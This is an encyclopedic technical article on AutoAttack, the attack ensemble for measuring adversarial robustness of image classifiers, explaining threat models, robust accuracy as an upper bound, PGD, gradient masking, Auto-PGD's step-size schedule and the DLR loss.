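# AutoAttack: a fixed ensemble of attacks for measuring adversarial robustness

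## Robust accuracy and why an attack can only bound it from above

AutoAttack tests how well an image classifier withstands small input changes chosen to make it fail. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, of the University of Tübingen, introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks on a classifier, with the same settings every time, and reports the percentage of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under all four. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses AutoAttack as its standard measure. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness.

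### Classifiers, perturbations and threat models

An image classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each of $K$ classes and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities without changing their order. The input image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels and three channels, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers.

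An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, even though its correct label has not changed. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) notes that the alteration can be so subtle that a human observer does not notice it.

"Slightly" needs a definition before anyone can measure anything, and the threat model supplies it. In the work on AutoAttack the threat model is a set of perturbations $\delta$ that the attacker may add to an image $x$:

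$$\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}, \quad \text{with every number in } x + \delta \text{ still between 0 and 1.}$$

Under the l-infinity norm, $\|\delta\|$ is the largest change to any single number, and under the l2 norm it is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Croce and colleagues limit the l-infinity norm to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and limit the l2 norm to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range.

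The two norms permit different perturbations. Changing all 3,072 numbers by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, far over the l2 limit of 0.5. The l2 limit does allow an attacker to change a single number by 0.5, half its range, which the l-infinity limit forbids. A robustness figure is therefore meaningful only when the data set, the norm and $\varepsilon$ are known.

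These limits are conventions from earlier literature, chosen so that no permitted change should alter an image's true label, but some changes do. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), researchers ran AutoAttack against their best CIFAR-10 model and asked people to classify the 2,629 of 10,000 images that the model then got wrong. Based on those answers and GPT-4's, they judged 727 of the images invalid. Average human accuracy on the attacked images comes to 90.46% if people would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, which the researchers assumed and did not test. A perfect score on this data set may be impossible for both people and networks.

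The norms are also a narrow model of what a real attacker might do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) called this kind of threat model "highly limited" but defended it because a classifier that fails under such small perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. Withstanding these perturbations does not show that a classifier would withstand realistic attacks.

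### What a failed attack proves

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in the threat model. For a classifier $f$ and $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\Big\{\, i : \arg\max_c f_c(x_i + \delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \in \Delta \Big\}.$$

$\Delta$ includes the zero perturbation, so an image the classifier misclassifies without any attack counts as a failure. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed ordinary ("clean") accuracy.

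Robust accuracy is hard to compute exactly because its definition covers every allowed change to an image. Even with only whole-number colour values, a limit of 8/255 leaves up to 17 choices for each of an image's 3,072 values, so the number of possible images can have about 3,780 digits, far too many to try. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that the running time of every known method grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger. In practice, people search for adversarial examples and count how often they find one.

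Finding an adversarial example proves that the classifier is not robust at that image. Anyone can check the result by measuring the size of the perturbation, running the classifier once and comparing its prediction with the label. A failed search does not prove robustness, because the attack has tested perhaps a few thousand points in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and an adversarial example may lie elsewhere.

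Write $B$ for the set of test images that the classifier gets wrong under at least one permitted perturbation, and $B_A$ for those on which attack $A$ produced such an error. Every image in $B_A$ is also in $B$, so

$$1 - \frac{|B_A|}{n} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{|B|}{n} = \text{robust accuracy}.$$

An evaluation reports the left-hand side, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy for any attack. A better attack can only lower it. How close the bound is to the true value depends on the quality of the attack, which can't be judged from the reported figure.

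A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof. Certification methods prove, one image at a time, that no perturbation in the threat model changes the decision, and the share of images with such a proof is the certified robust accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between this figure and the accuracy measured under attack. According to Croce and colleagues, the certified figure is often far below the true value, especially for networks not trained for certification, and the upper bound from attacks is typically much closer.

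### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks treat the search as an optimization problem. The attacker picks a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and looks for the permitted perturbation that makes it largest. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L(x, y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j},$$

which is close to zero while the correct class $y$ holds nearly all the probability and rises as that probability falls. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each of the image's numbers, the direction in which a tiny change raises the loss.

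Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows this gradient in small steps. In the l-infinity case its update is

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\Big( x^{(k)} + \eta \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\big) \Big).$$

$S$ is the set of images that the threat model permits, $\eta$ is the step size, and $P_S$ is the projection, which replaces a point outside $S$ with the nearest point in $S$. For the l-infinity norm, the projection clips each pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. The run starts from the original image or from a random point in $S$, and $\eta$ stays constant.

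Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) established PGD's reputation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better perturbations, but acknowledged that PGD might have missed isolated maxima with higher loss.

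Their results show how much measured robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack. Against one CIFAR-10 network at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, an attack that takes a single large step along the sign of the gradient left 56.1% of the images correctly classified. PGD left 50.0% with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20. The network has a single true robust accuracy, which is at most 45.8%, so the one-step attack overstated it by at least ten points.

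The step size can mislead in the same way. If $\eta$ is too small, the run ends before making much progress, and if it is too large, the run jumps back and forth across $S$ without settling on a peak. Croce and Hein give the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two reasons PGD fails, and AutoAttack's version of PGD adjusts its step size automatically.

PGD needs the gradient and therefore the network's weights. Attacks that assume complete knowledge of the network are called white-box attacks. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the output, which may contain all the class scores or just the winning label. One black-box method is to train a substitute network, attack it, and try the resulting images on the target. Carlini and colleagues insist on white-box evaluation, following the old security principle that a defense should not depend on keeping its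 design secret. A defense that is robust against an attacker who knows everything is also robust against one who knows less.

### Adversarial training and gradient masking

The same attack can serve as a defense. In adversarial training, the developer runs PGD on each batch of training images and then updates the network's weights $\theta$ so that it classifies the altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a minimum over a maximum:

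$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. The 45.8% above belongs to a network trained this way. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training of the same kind of network. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists adversarial training as empirically robust, but notes that it scales poorly with model size and does not carry over from one threat model to another.

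Other defenses looked robust only because they made the gradient useless to attacks that follow it. Consider a classifier that first rounds every colour value to the nearest of ten evenly spaced levels. Between two rounding thresholds, a small change in the image has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays where it started. PGD then finds almost no adversarial examples, and the measured robust accuracy is close to the clean accuracy. The thresholds are only about 28/255 apart, however. If the colour values are evenly spread, a change of 8/255 can push more than half of them over a threshold, and each one that crosses changes the network's input by a full 28/255. Adversarial examples still exist, and the rounding may even have made them easier to produce.

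*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) named this gradient masking and got around such defenses by attacking a substitute network. A white-box attacker can more simply compute the output with the rounding in place and the gradient as if the rounding were absent. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used a version of this against thermometer encoding, a published defense that replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, thermometer encoding had a claimed accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.031$. The attack reduced this to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

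### Evaluation before 2020

Thermometer encoding was one of nine defenses from ICLR 2018 that Athalye and colleagues examined. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that follows from a defense's design, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two, whose claimed robustness they could not reduce, both used adversarial training. Some of the original evaluations had been very limited. One defense, which switches off neurons at random, had been tested only with a single gradient step, computed from one draw of the randomness. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws, took many steps, and reduced the defense's accuracy to 0% at $\varepsilon = 0.031$.

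Athalye and colleagues also published five warning signs of a masked gradient, but cautioned that the signs might not cover every case. Two of the signs are a one-step attack that beats an iterative one and a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. An iterative attack should win because it takes more steps, and a white-box attack because it has more information about the model. Other researchers came to treat the list as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some masked models show none of the signs clearly enough for the list to be conclusive.

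Carlini and colleagues went much further in their 2019 guidelines. They ask for a precise threat model, a check that doubling the number of iterations does not help the attack, at least one attack without gradients, and above all adaptive attacks, designed for the particular defense by someone trying hard to break it. They argue that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because those attacks and settings were developed for older defenses. They describe their checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn readers against following it mechanically.

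In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences, although the developers of all thirteen had attempted adaptive evaluations. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need careful tuning to the specific defense. That same year, Croce and Hein also found that papers could greatly overstate robustness even when their authors had tried to follow the guidelines. They attributed this to the lack of a protocol that works reliably without new tuning for every defense, and set out to build one.

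AutoAttack is that protocol. It runs four attacks on each image. Two are versions of PGD with a self-adjusting step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a new loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that alters random square patches of the image. The user doesn't have to tune anything, and an image counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. The reported robust accuracy is still an upper bound, because another attack might break more images. Its creators wrote that they did not consider AutoAttack the ultimate adversarial attack and that it should become "the minimal test for any new defense".

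## Auto-PGD: how the step size sets itself

Croce and Hein find three faults in PGD as researchers usually run it. First, it uses a fixed step size, which does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems. Second, it does not adjust to the iteration budget. The loss climbs for a few iterations and then levels off, so a run of 1,000 iterations can be barely stronger than a run of 100. Third, the step size stays the same whether the loss is climbing, stuck or oscillating.

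Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, describe how a run gets stuck. Under the l-infinity norm, each update moves every colour value up or down by exactly the step size before the projection. If the loss is highest between two points that such moves can reach, the gradient at each point points towards the other, and the run alternates between them. Each move depends only on the gradient at the current point, so a run that returns to a point keeps repeating the same moves. In one of their 1,000-iteration runs against a CIFAR-10 network, with a step of $\varepsilon/4$, such a cycle began after 845 iterations and made the remaining 155 useless.

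Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a very large step to search widely, then shrinks it in stages to home in on a local maximum of the loss. At checkpoints set by the iteration budget, it reduces the step if the loss has not improved enough.

### The update

Write $f(x)$ for the loss at image $x$ with its correct label. For the l-infinity norm, one iteration of Auto-PGD computes

$$z^{(k+1)} = P_S\Big( x^{(k)} + \eta^{(k)} \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla f(x^{(k)})\big) \Big),$$

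$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\Big( x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\big(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\big(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)}\big) \Big), \qquad \alpha = 0.75.$$

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second line moves three quarters of the way to $z^{(k+1)}$ and adds a quarter of the previous move as momentum. The first iteration has no previous move and is a plain PGD step. For the l2 norm, the gradient divided by its Euclidean length replaces the sign of the gradient.

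The step size $\eta$ starts at $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the range that the l-infinity threat model allows each colour value. From any point, a step of that size moves every value with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its range. Because the early steps are so large, Croce and Hein added the momentum to keep some influence from the previous step.

For example, suppose $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and we track one colour value's change from the original image, in units of 1/255. The run starts at 0, and the first gradient is positive, so the value moves up by 16 and the projection clips it to +8. If the next gradient is negative, ordinary PGD moves the value to −8, and it could then swing between the two edges for the rest of the run. Auto-PGD instead moves it to $8 + 0.75 \times (-16) + 0.25 \times 8 = -2$, inside the range, where the gradient gives new information.

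### Checkpoints and the two tests

Auto-PGD reconsiders the step size only at certain iterations, called checkpoints. Let $d_j$ be the length of the $j$-th period between checkpoints, as a share of the budget of $N$ iterations. The first period has $d_1 = 0.22$, and the later ones follow from

$$d_{j+1} = \max\{\, d_j - 0.03,\ 0.06 \,\}.$$

Each period is shorter than the one before by 3% of the budget, but never shorter than 6% of the budget. The checkpoint $w_j$ comes at the end of the $j$-th period, rounded up to a whole iteration, and $w_0 = 0$. With $N = 100$ the periods last 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6 iterations, so the checkpoints are at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With $N = 1{,}000$ every period is ten times as long and the step cannot be shortened before iteration 220, so the first 100 iterations of that run differ from a complete run of 100.

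At each checkpoint Auto-PGD halves the step size if at least one of two tests gives a positive result.

- **Too few rises.** Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss:
$$\#\big\{\, i : w_{j-1} \le i < w_j,\ f(x^{(i+1)}) > f(x^{(i)}) \,\big\} < 0.75\,(w_j - w_{j-1}).$$
- **Stagnation.** The step size was not halved at the last checkpoint, and the run has found no new highest loss since then.

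The first period has 22 steps, and 75% of 22 is 16.5, so at least 17 steps must raise the loss for the step size to stay at $2\varepsilon$.

Croce and Hein included the stagnation test to catch cycles that the count of rises would miss. For example, a run might cycle through four points, with the loss rising slightly on three steps and dropping back on the fourth. Three quarters of the steps raise the loss, which is enough to pass the count, but the best loss doesn't improve. The stagnation test doesn't apply in the period right after a halving, so the run has one full period at the new step size to beat its best loss. The step size can still be halved at several checkpoints in a row if too few steps raise the loss.

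After halving the step size, Auto-PGD goes back to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. A smaller step makes the search more local, so it makes sense to search around the best point found. At the end, the algorithm outputs the point with the highest loss from the whole run, even if it isn't the last one.

The last checkpoint of a 100-iteration run has no effect, because in the published pseudocode the check at iteration 99 comes after the algorithm has computed the hundredth and final point. At most seven halvings can therefore affect the run, taking the step size from $2\varepsilon$ down to $\varepsilon/64$.

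### One run at ε = 8/255

The table shows the step size during a hypothetical run of 100 iterations on one image. Step sizes are in units of 1/255, and "needed" is the smallest number of rises that passes the 75% test.

| Iterations | Step size | Rises | Needed | New highest loss | At the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 16 | 12 | 17 | yes | halve |
| 23–41 | 8 | 15 | 15 | yes | keep |
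| 42–57 | 8 | 12 | 12 | no | halve |
| 58–70 | 4 | 11 | 10 | yes | keep |
| 71–80 | 4 | 6 | 8 | yes | halve |
| 81–87 | 2 | 4 | 6 | yes | halve |
| 88–93 | 1 | 5 | 5 | yes | keep |
| 94–100 | 1 | | | | the run ends |

In the first period the step is so long that the run jumps across the permitted range. Only 12 of 22 steps raise the loss, so Auto-PGD halves the step and returns to the best point. The shorter step works well up to iteration 41, but then the run starts to circle. Of the next 16 steps, 12 raise the loss, which is exactly 75%, so the step would stay the same if Auto-PGD used only this count. But the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, so Auto-PGD halves the step under the stagnation test. On another image the loss might climb steadily from the start, and the step would stay at 16 for much longer.

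The torchattacks library halves the step if the number of rises is at most 75% of the period, whereas the paper's formula requires it to be strictly less than 75%. The two rules differ only when the number is exactly 75%. In a 100-iteration run, this can happen only between iterations 41 and 57, the one period in which 75% is a whole number.

### What "parameter-free" means

Auto-PGD's constants are 0.75 for the momentum, 0.75 for the share of steps that must increase the objective, $2\varepsilon$ for the first step, and 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06 for the checkpoints. Croce and Hein acknowledge that a user could adjust them, but call the attack parameter-free because they fixed the values once for all models, data sets and norms, and left only the number of iterations free. AutoAttack fixes that too, at 100 per run. The constants are written into the code, and *apgd eval*, a copy on the model-sharing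 site Hugging Face, sets the checkpoint periods to 0.22, 0.06 and 0.03 of the iteration budget. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes the same division into exploration and exploitation, with checkpoints that grow denser towards the end.

With Auto-PGD, the strength of the attack no longer depends on the person running it. Someone who tests their own defense with PGD has to pick a step size, and a poor choice, deliberate or not, makes the defense look more robust than it is. Auto-PGD sets the step size automatically, so two groups who test the same network should get nearly the same result.

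Auto-PGD is called parameter-free, but its constants may have been tuned on data. Croce and Hein explain why the schedule explores for a long time at first and checks progress more often later, but they do not derive 0.22 or 0.75 from theory. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2022) borrows the schedule for attacks on statistical tests but starts with a step of $\varepsilon$, half the original. Using the sign of the gradient is also a choice. In *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023), a version of Auto-PGD that follows the raw gradient reduced robust accuracy to 0.6 to 3.0 points below the sign-based version's result after two steps, on all eight networks tested at $\varepsilon = 16/255$.

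Although Auto-PGD is "parameter-free", its frozen values are not necessarily the best ones for every model. Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much better other checkpoint constants could be. Their attack chooses its directions differently from Auto-PGD but uses the same rule for halving the step, as does the earlier attack in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022). They used a search program to try 100 settings on each of five CIFAR-10 networks and settled on 0.43, 0.24 and 0.08 in place of 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06. In a run of 100 iterations, the new values put the checkpoints at 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94, so the attack explores at full step size for almost twice as long.

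On the five networks used for the search, the new constants lowered the measured robust accuracy by at most 0.21 points. Yamamura and colleagues ran a fairer test on nine other networks, attacking each with two losses and changing only the constants in the older conjugate-gradient attack. Measured robust accuracy was lower with the new constants in 14 of the 18 comparisons, with changes between −0.22 and +0.26 points. The original constants are thus slightly off the optimum for that attack, but the effect on measured accuracy is small. All of these networks came from the RobustBench leaderboard, however, and the finding may not apply to models with masked gradients, which are much more sensitive to the step size.

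Other attacks reduce the step on a preset schedule, regardless of how the loss changes during a run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes two of them, both with 100 iterations and a first step of $2\varepsilon$. GAMA-PGD divides the step by ten at iterations 60 and 85, and the MD attack lowers it to zero along a cosine curve, twice.

### Auto-PGD against ordinary PGD

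Croce and Hein first tested whether Auto-PGD adapts to its iteration budget. They attacked two adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and two for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using 1,000 test images each. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at each of seven step sizes, from $\varepsilon/100$ to $2\varepsilon$, and Auto-PGD with budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss than PGD at every budget, and nearly always a lower robust accuracy. With a larger budget, its loss rose more slowly but ended higher, as one would expect if longer exploration leads to a higher final loss. The PGD runs levelled off early at every step size.

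Croce and Hein's main comparison covers 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and ImageNet. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts per image. They ran six versions of PGD, with steps of $\varepsilon/10$, $\varepsilon/4$ and $2\varepsilon$, each with and without momentum. For each network, they compared Auto-PGD with the best of the six. This is a demanding standard, since a user would have to run all six to identify it.

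They repeated the comparison with three losses: the cross-entropy, the CW loss of Carlini and Wagner (the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the correct class), and their own DLR loss, which divides that difference by another difference of logits. The last column gives the averages for PGD with momentum and a step size of $\varepsilon/4$, which was most often the best of the six versions.

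| Loss | Networks (of 43) on which Auto-PGD beat the best PGD version | Average robust accuracy, Auto-PGD | Average robust accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 | 54.00% | 54.84% |
| CW | 37 | 49.46% | 50.42% |
| DLR | 35 | 48.53% | 50.47% |

The counts include ties. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD tied with the best PGD version on two of the 32 networks. On six other networks, trained for l2 robustness, Auto-PGD gave the lowest robust accuracy on four, five and four networks with the three losses, respectively.

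Auto-PGD's advantage is uneven across networks. With the cross-entropy loss, its median lead over PGD with momentum and a step size of $\varepsilon/4$ is only a quarter of a percentage point, and seven of the 43 networks account for about three quarters of the total gap. On a typical adversarially trained network, the two attacks are nearly equal. For example, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 44.56% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 44.81% under PGD with momentum.

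Auto-PGD is most useful on networks where PGD's results depend heavily on the step size. Against a CIFAR-10 defense by Mustafa and colleagues, the six versions of PGD gave robust accuracies from 4.39% to 17.06%, depending mostly on the step size. Auto-PGD, which needs no hand-picked step size, gave 4.48%. The best fixed step also varies between networks. A step of $2\varepsilon$ was best for this defense, but against one by Pang and colleagues at $\varepsilon = 0.02$, that step without momentum gave 17.23%, while $\varepsilon/4$ gave 5.96% and Auto-PGD gave 3.53%.

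### Where the extreme step wins

With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD was weaker than the best version of PGD on 11 networks. On five of them the difference was negligible, at less than 0.1 points. On the other six it ranged from 2.2 to 6.8 points, and the strongest version was always PGD without momentum and with the extreme step size of $2\varepsilon$. Against a defense by Zhang and Xu, for example, that version lowered accuracy to 62.52%, while Auto-PGD lowered it only to 69.36%.

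On most other networks, a step of $2\varepsilon$ does clearly worse than a shorter one. Croce and Hein suspect that the defenses where the longer step works better have distorted the loss so badly that following the gradient soon stops increasing it. Jumping from edge to edge of the permitted range would then be an "informed random search", which finds by chance adversarial examples that smaller steps would miss.

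The step-size schedule can explain why Auto-PGD falls behind on defenses that mask gradients, even though it starts with the same step size. If the gradient doesn't reliably show how to increase the loss, fewer than 75% of the steps will probably raise it, and Auto-PGD then halves the step size at one checkpoint after another. It also keeps returning to the point with the highest loss so far, which under such a defense may be far from any adversarial example. Halving is meant for cases where progress stalls because the step is too long, but here it stalls because the gradient is unreliable.

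Even the lowest accuracies in this comparison greatly overestimate the networks' true robustness. The complete AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of all six networks far below what any version of PGD achieved, with the defense by Zhang and Xu falling to 36.45%. A better step size would not have closed this gap, since most of it comes from the choice of loss and from attacks that work differently.

### Later tests

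The comparison comes from the inventors of Auto-PGD, so independent tests are especially important. Doldo and colleagues (2025) ran one and concluded that PGD with a fixed step is often the more powerful attack. They tested both attacks on seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, using the cross-entropy loss and 500 iterations per image for each attack, and set the fixed step to $\varepsilon/4$. Fixed-step PGD gave the lower robust accuracy on five of the seven networks, and the difference was between 7 and 12 percentage points on four of those five.

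Gaps of that size are hard to reconcile with other measurements. For one of the four networks, the CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues, Doldo and colleagues report 69.35% under Auto-PGD. Croce and Hein had measured 61.47% on the same network with the same loss and $\varepsilon$, also using five runs of 100 iterations. The two groups' PGD figures, 62.02% and 61.86%, agree well.

A second case is the vision transformer XCiT-L12, again on CIFAR-10, for which Doldo and colleagues report 70.09% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD. *Less is more?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single run of Auto-PGD per image succeeded on about 40% of 1,000 test images, so the network's robust accuracy is at most about 60%. The most likely explanation is that something went wrong in Doldo and colleagues' runs of Auto-PGD. On the three networks without a large gap, Auto-PGD was stronger than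 their best version of PGD on two, by 0.2 and 1.0 points, and weaker on the third, by 0.6 points.

Doldo and colleagues' criticism of the 2020 comparison is sounder. A PGD run gains nothing from further iterations once it enters a cycle, but Croce and Hein's baseline continued such runs. Doldo and colleagues instead restart from a random point as soon as they detect a cycle, so the same budget covers more starting points. In their tests, this lowered robust accuracy by up to 0.34 points, about as much as Auto-PGD's lead on a typical network. PGD with these restarts and a sensible fixed step may therefore match Auto-PGD on well-behaved models. However, Doldo and colleagues chose their step of $\varepsilon/4$ partly from Croce and Hein's results, so they benefited from an earlier search over step sizes.

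Melis and colleagues tested AutoAttack's components separately on four networks, but they did not vary the step-size schedule. For Auto-PGD, they compared starting from a random point with starting from the original image. With the cross-entropy loss and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the choice changed the share of successful attacks by at most 0.3 percentage points on three adversarially trained networks. On the fourth, a defense that relies on obfuscated gradients, the random start raised the share from 64.3% to 65.6%.

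## Loss functions that rescaling the scores cannot disable

No step size helps if the gradient is zero. With the cross-entropy loss, this happens on some networks that are not robust at all. Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss to avoid this problem by keeping the same value when all the logits are multiplied by a positive constant.

### How the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

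The cross-entropy loss, $L = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, has the derivative $p_y - 1$ with respect to the correct logit and $p_i$ with respect to any other logit $z_i$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

The second form follows because the wrong classes' probabilities add up to $1 - p_y$. Each term raises one wrong logit relative to the correct one and is weighted by the wrong class's probability. If the network is correct and very confident, all these weights are close to zero.

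In exact arithmetic, small weights would not matter under the l-infinity norm, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. But computers usually run networks in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits and cannot represent positive numbers much below $10^{-45}$. Once the correct logit leads the runner-up by about 17, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1, and the term that lowers the correct logit disappears. At a lead of roughly 87 to 104, depending on the hardware, the wrong classes' probabilities become exactly zero. The whole gradient is then zero, and so is its sign, so PGD does not change the input. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) also identifies rounding and underflow as key sources of error in cross-entropy attacks.

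A large lead does not make a network robust, because multiplying all its logits by 100 makes every lead 100 times larger but leaves every decision, and therefore its robust accuracy, unchanged. Croce and Hein had already described this problem in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). It can also arise by accident. According to *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022), training can correct a misclassified example just by enlarging the network's weights, and if the weights keep growing, the gradient may vanish.

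### The rescaling experiment

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and attacked each version with 100 iterations of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, using 1,000 test images and $\varepsilon = 0.031$. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits reduced the share of zeros and made the measured robust accuracy much lower, although all four versions classify every input the same way.

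The results on the full test set show how large the error can be. The network's clean accuracy is 81.30%. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss (APGD-CE) lowered it only to 79.67%, while Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss (APGD-T) lowered it to 41.16%. With five restarts, the cross-entropy figure fell only to 78.94%, and all six versions of PGD gave the same result, whatever their step size. This would happen if the runs never left their starting points and a few random starts happened to be adversarial. Atzmon and colleagues avoided this mistake and reported 43.17%, about three points above AutoAttack's 40.22%.

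The scale of the logits affects the cross-entropy gradient even without rounding errors, because it determines how the gradient divides its weight among the wrong classes. With logits of 10, 8, 5 and 3, where the first class is correct, the runner-up receives 95% of that weight. If all four logits are divided by 100, the runner-up receives 34%, and the attack pushes almost equally towards all three wrong classes.

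This may explain why some defenses need the opposite correction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) attacked GAIRAT, a form of adversarial training that gives training images different weights. The attack multiplied the model's logits by 10 before the softmax. The paper attributes the attack's success to a stronger gradient, but PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a change in the gradient's direction seems a more likely explanation. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) tried factors from 0.1 to 100 and found that the robust accuracy of GAIRAT and a similar defense, MAIL, tended to fall as the factor grew. On the paper's own defense, AutoAttack still gave a lower robust accuracy than any of the factors did.

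### The CW loss

The CW loss avoids probabilities and compares two logits directly:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x, y) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y.$$

The CW loss is shift-invariant but not scale-invariant. Adding a constant to all the logits changes both terms equally and leaves the loss unchanged, while multiplying the logits by $\alpha$ multiplies the loss by $\alpha$.

The sign of the DLR loss shows whether the attack has succeeded. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) proves that both CW and DLR are negative when the classification is correct and at least zero when it is wrong, counting ties as errors. The cross-entropy loss has no threshold that separates correct from wrong classifications. In a ten-class problem, a correct classification with $p_y = 0.2$ has a loss of 1.61, while a wrong one with $p_y = 0.45$ has a loss of 0.80.

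The gradient of the CW loss is $\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y$, where $i$ is the strongest wrong class. Multiplying the scores by a constant factor changes the gradient's length but not its sign, so the l-infinity attack takes the same steps. The CW loss therefore works well on the network by Atzmon and colleagues, where the best PGD version with this loss left 40.21% robust accuracy. Croce and Hein claim only that an extreme rescaling could "in principle" mask the CW gradient, so their rescaling experiment is a strong argument against cross-entropy but not against CW.

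A more practical weakness of CW is that it depends on the scale of the logits, which can vary between images. An attack can raise the loss from −2 to −0.2 by finding an image whose logits are all a tenth as large, without getting any closer to a wrong decision. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) uses this weakness to defend against black-box attacks by multiplying the logits by a random positive factor, so the margin fluctuates for reasons unrelated to the attacker's changes to the image.

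### The DLR loss and its targeted version

The DLR loss divides the CW loss by the gap between the highest and the third-highest logit. If $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \dots$ are the classes in order of decreasing logit,

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = \frac{\mathrm{CW}(x, y)}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Adding a constant to all the logits leaves both differences in DLR unchanged, and multiplying the logits by a positive factor leaves the ratio unchanged. This holds even if the factor varies from image to image, so random logit scaling would not affect a DLR value computed from the scores of a single query.

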